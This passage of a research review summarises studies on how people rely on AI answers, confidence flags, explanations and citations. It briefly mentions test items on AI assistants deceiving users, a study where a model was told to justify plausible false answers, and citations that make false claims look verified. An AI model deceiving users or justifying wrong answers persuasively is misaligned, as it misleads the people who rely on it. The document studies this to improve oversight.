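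With quotations and a majority vote, the combined system reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. Practice may explain part of this improvement, because the researchers let people who had taken part before join that round. In a later round, practiced workers reached 82.7% on all sentences without help. The combined system then scored 90.3% without quotations and 90.5% with them. Showing these workers everything, including the confidence score, reduced their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. An experienced reviewer may therefore gain little from quotations that are easy to find anyway, and could still be misled by a verdict.

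### A follow-up on harder questions

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same approach on 1,886 questions from nine tests covering long texts, expert science, web search and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. GPT-5 mini answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, compared with 49.9% for a majority vote of online workers. Sending questions to people by confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points that could easily be due to chance.

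One reason for the small gain is that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Even a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The confidence scores also missed most of these questions. Their AUROC on the deception tests was about 0.5, so choosing questions at random would have worked about as well.

The researchers then gave new participants the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on 122 questions where its confidence was low. Showing two answers is a way of stating a specific doubt, like telling the memo's reviewer that the contract ends on either 31 March or 30 June. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. The accuracy of the majority vote rose less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

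Most of the improvement came on the 46 questions the AI had answered correctly, where individual accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 it had answered wrongly, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. Participants also tended to favor the first of the two answers even when the second was right. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, but it would not count under the definition Jain's team used, because accuracy never fell below the unaided level.

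Another group received each question in parts, with the AI's answer to each part and an orange flag wherever its confidence was below 80%. Participants had to answer the flagged parts, and the AI combined everything into a final answer. The majority vote was right on 29.5% of the 122 questions, compared with 35.2% without help. All of the loss came from 17 questions about possible deception in a conversation. For these, the AI had divided up the conversation's topic, such as gardening advice, and left out whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. On the other 105 questions, the majority vote was right 34% of the time with the flagged parts and 32% without help. The memo's reviewer could have the same problem if the list of doubts left out the claim that mattered.

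### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An explanation can persuade people even if it contains nothing they can check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight hard yes-or-no questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the answers were right, and each came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

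| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right ones by 6. But when an explanation accompanied the sources, agreement with wrong answers was almost as high as with no support.

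Accuracy was low throughout because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. Reviewers can't always expect sources as good as the ones in this study, which were all real and relevant and tended to be accurate even when Theta's answer was wrong.

Some explanations also contradicted themselves, which gave readers a reason to doubt them. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Readers can find such an error without opening a source, though most still accepted the answer. This comparison is less certain than the one for sources because the contradictions occurred naturally and in only three questions, and those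 questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

The task also matters. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first asked 27 people to work out the missing part of a visual pattern. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when participants saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Their confidence didn't rise until they saw the explanation. In a second experiment with 100 people, the AI's answer again improved accuracy, but explanations, heatmaps and probabilities brought no statistically significant further gain.

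Explanations helped people a great deal on LSAT questions. Each group of 20 people answered ten questions, six of which the AI had answered correctly. Accuracy was 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer, 47.0% for those who also saw probabilities for each option, 55.5% for those who saw the answer with a human expert's explanation, and 72.5% for those who saw it with an explanation by ChatGPT-5. The ChatGPT-5 group was more accurate than the AI, which scored 60%, and corrected 47.5% of its errors, compared with 27.5% for the answer-only group.

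A likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument about it, so the reader can check each step against the question and notice a bad one. A reviewer who hasn't seen a contract can't check an explanation of why it ends in March, however clear the reasoning is. The result needs repeating with larger groups, but it suggests that reviewers should get explanations for claims they can test by reasoning, and source passages for factual claims.

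### Retrieved passages or an AI's justification

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of support. They gave 162 people 15 answers that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong because the researchers had asked the model for plausible but false ones. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search matched most closely to the answer, and the third read an AI's statement about whether the article supported the answer.

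| Support | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 26% | 9% |
| Three retrieved paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 19% | 16% |
| AI-written statement | 25.4 | 80.8% | 60% | 2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the difference in how many errors people caught is large and statistically clear. Over 100 answers, people using the AI-written statements would finish about 13 minutes sooner than people using the retrieved paragraphs, but would accept about 12 more wrong answers. People using the paragraphs would finish about 21 minutes sooner than people using the whole article without accepting more wrong answers, but would reject about five more right ones.

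The AI-written statements had a disadvantage that a developer could remove. The researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the false ones, but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. Despite its instructions, the model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong. A model told to look for errors might mislead people less.

Retrieved paragraphs are also less suitable for checking some claims. When an answer was a list or a summary of several parts of the article, people who had the whole article were the most accurate, although their lead over the paragraph group could be due to chance. A retrieved paragraph would probably be enough to check a contract's end date, which usually appears in one clause, but checking a claim that the contract has no penalty for late delivery would require reading all of it.

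### Whether a doubt leads people to the evidence

A warning and a source could work well together if the warning made people open the source. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a 2025 pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, tested this with six people. Half of the answers to quiz questions came with "I'm not sure". Separately, half had a citation that matched the answer, and the rest had an unrelated one. Participants could click a button to see the source.

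Six people checked the source for 70% of the answers that included "I'm not sure" and 30% of those that didn't. After checking, they accepted 57.8% of answers with a matching citation and 16.1% of those with an unrelated one. Developers would hope for this response, but six people are too few to show how common it is.

The acceptance rates also seem inconsistent. Across all trials, participants accepted 55% of the answers with unrelated citations. If they accepted only 16.1% of the ones they checked, they must have accepted practically all the ones they didn't. The same calculation for answers with matching citations gives an acceptance rate of about 62% when unchecked. This difference is hard to explain, because people who never opened the source couldn't have known whether the citation matched. Sohn and colleagues also report that the hedge lowered acceptance more when citations didn't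 match, but the extra reduction was only two answers out of 60. The increase in checking is the more useful result, and it needs a larger test.

The larger studies give only indirect evidence. Workers in the Google DeepMind study tended to spend longer on a sentence when they could see the AI's confidence. But in the medical study described earlier, people who saw detailed percentages checked less than the control group. Neither study tested a plain statement that the model hadn't checked a particular claim.

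*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) came closer by combining specific warnings with evidence. Its software splits an AI's answer into claims, matches them with claims and evidence in scientific papers, and marks the ones the papers don't support. It also shows relevant claims that the answer left out. In the study, 26 people from a research organization edited AI-written text with this software and with a basic version that had ordinary citations.

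Participants trusted the AI less after using the detailed version but didn't edit its text measurably more. Many liked the idea of the breakdown, though it cluttered the screen and the sessions were short. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that people kept relying on the AI's text to avoid demanding work. The study measured how much text people changed, so a participant who corrected one important number would hardly have affected the result. The study still shows that reviewers can have the doubts and the evidence but lack the time to use them.

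### Unread links and the cost of checking

Evidence can increase trust even if nobody reads it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer, which came with no citation, one or five. People trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust about as much as five. Some citations were links taken at random from other people's questions. People trusted answers with these random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but more than answers with none.

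Participants checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. Checking meant hovering over a citation number to see the web address, so the figure doesn't show that anyone read a source. People who checked tended to trust the answer less, either because of what they saw or because they already had doubts.

In the experiment with the fictional model Theta, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. Participants opened at least one source for about a quarter of the answers that had sources. When they did, they were right 60.1% of the time and took 2.11 minutes, compared with 49.2% and 1.08 minutes when they didn't. If opening the sources caused the whole difference, each additional right answer took a little over nine minutes of extra work. The true figure is uncertain because participants chose when to open a source, and the more careful ones may have done so more often.

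Checking was also slow in the Google DeepMind study. The workers who tested the different displays checked about 14 sentences an hour, and every form of help made them slower. At that rate, checking all ten claims in the memo would take more than 40 minutes. A specific doubt could make evidence more useful by showing people which claims to check. In the memo example, checking the two doubtful claims found more than four times as many errors as checking two at random, and would take about the same time.

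Developers can make the evidence easier to use by putting it on the same screen as the answer. The fact-checking experiment described earlier used this layout, and most participants opened both documents for every claim. According to Sun, the layout led them to use the sources much more than people use ordinary links.

But a source on the screen doesn't help if it doesn't support the claim. Sohn and colleagues cite a finding that about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations don't. If nobody reads such a citation, it may be worse than none, because it makes a false claim look verified. Software can catch some of these before a reviewer sees them, as the climate-writing tool did when it searched the documents for each quotation. A reader would still have to notice that a real quotation came from an old version of the contract.
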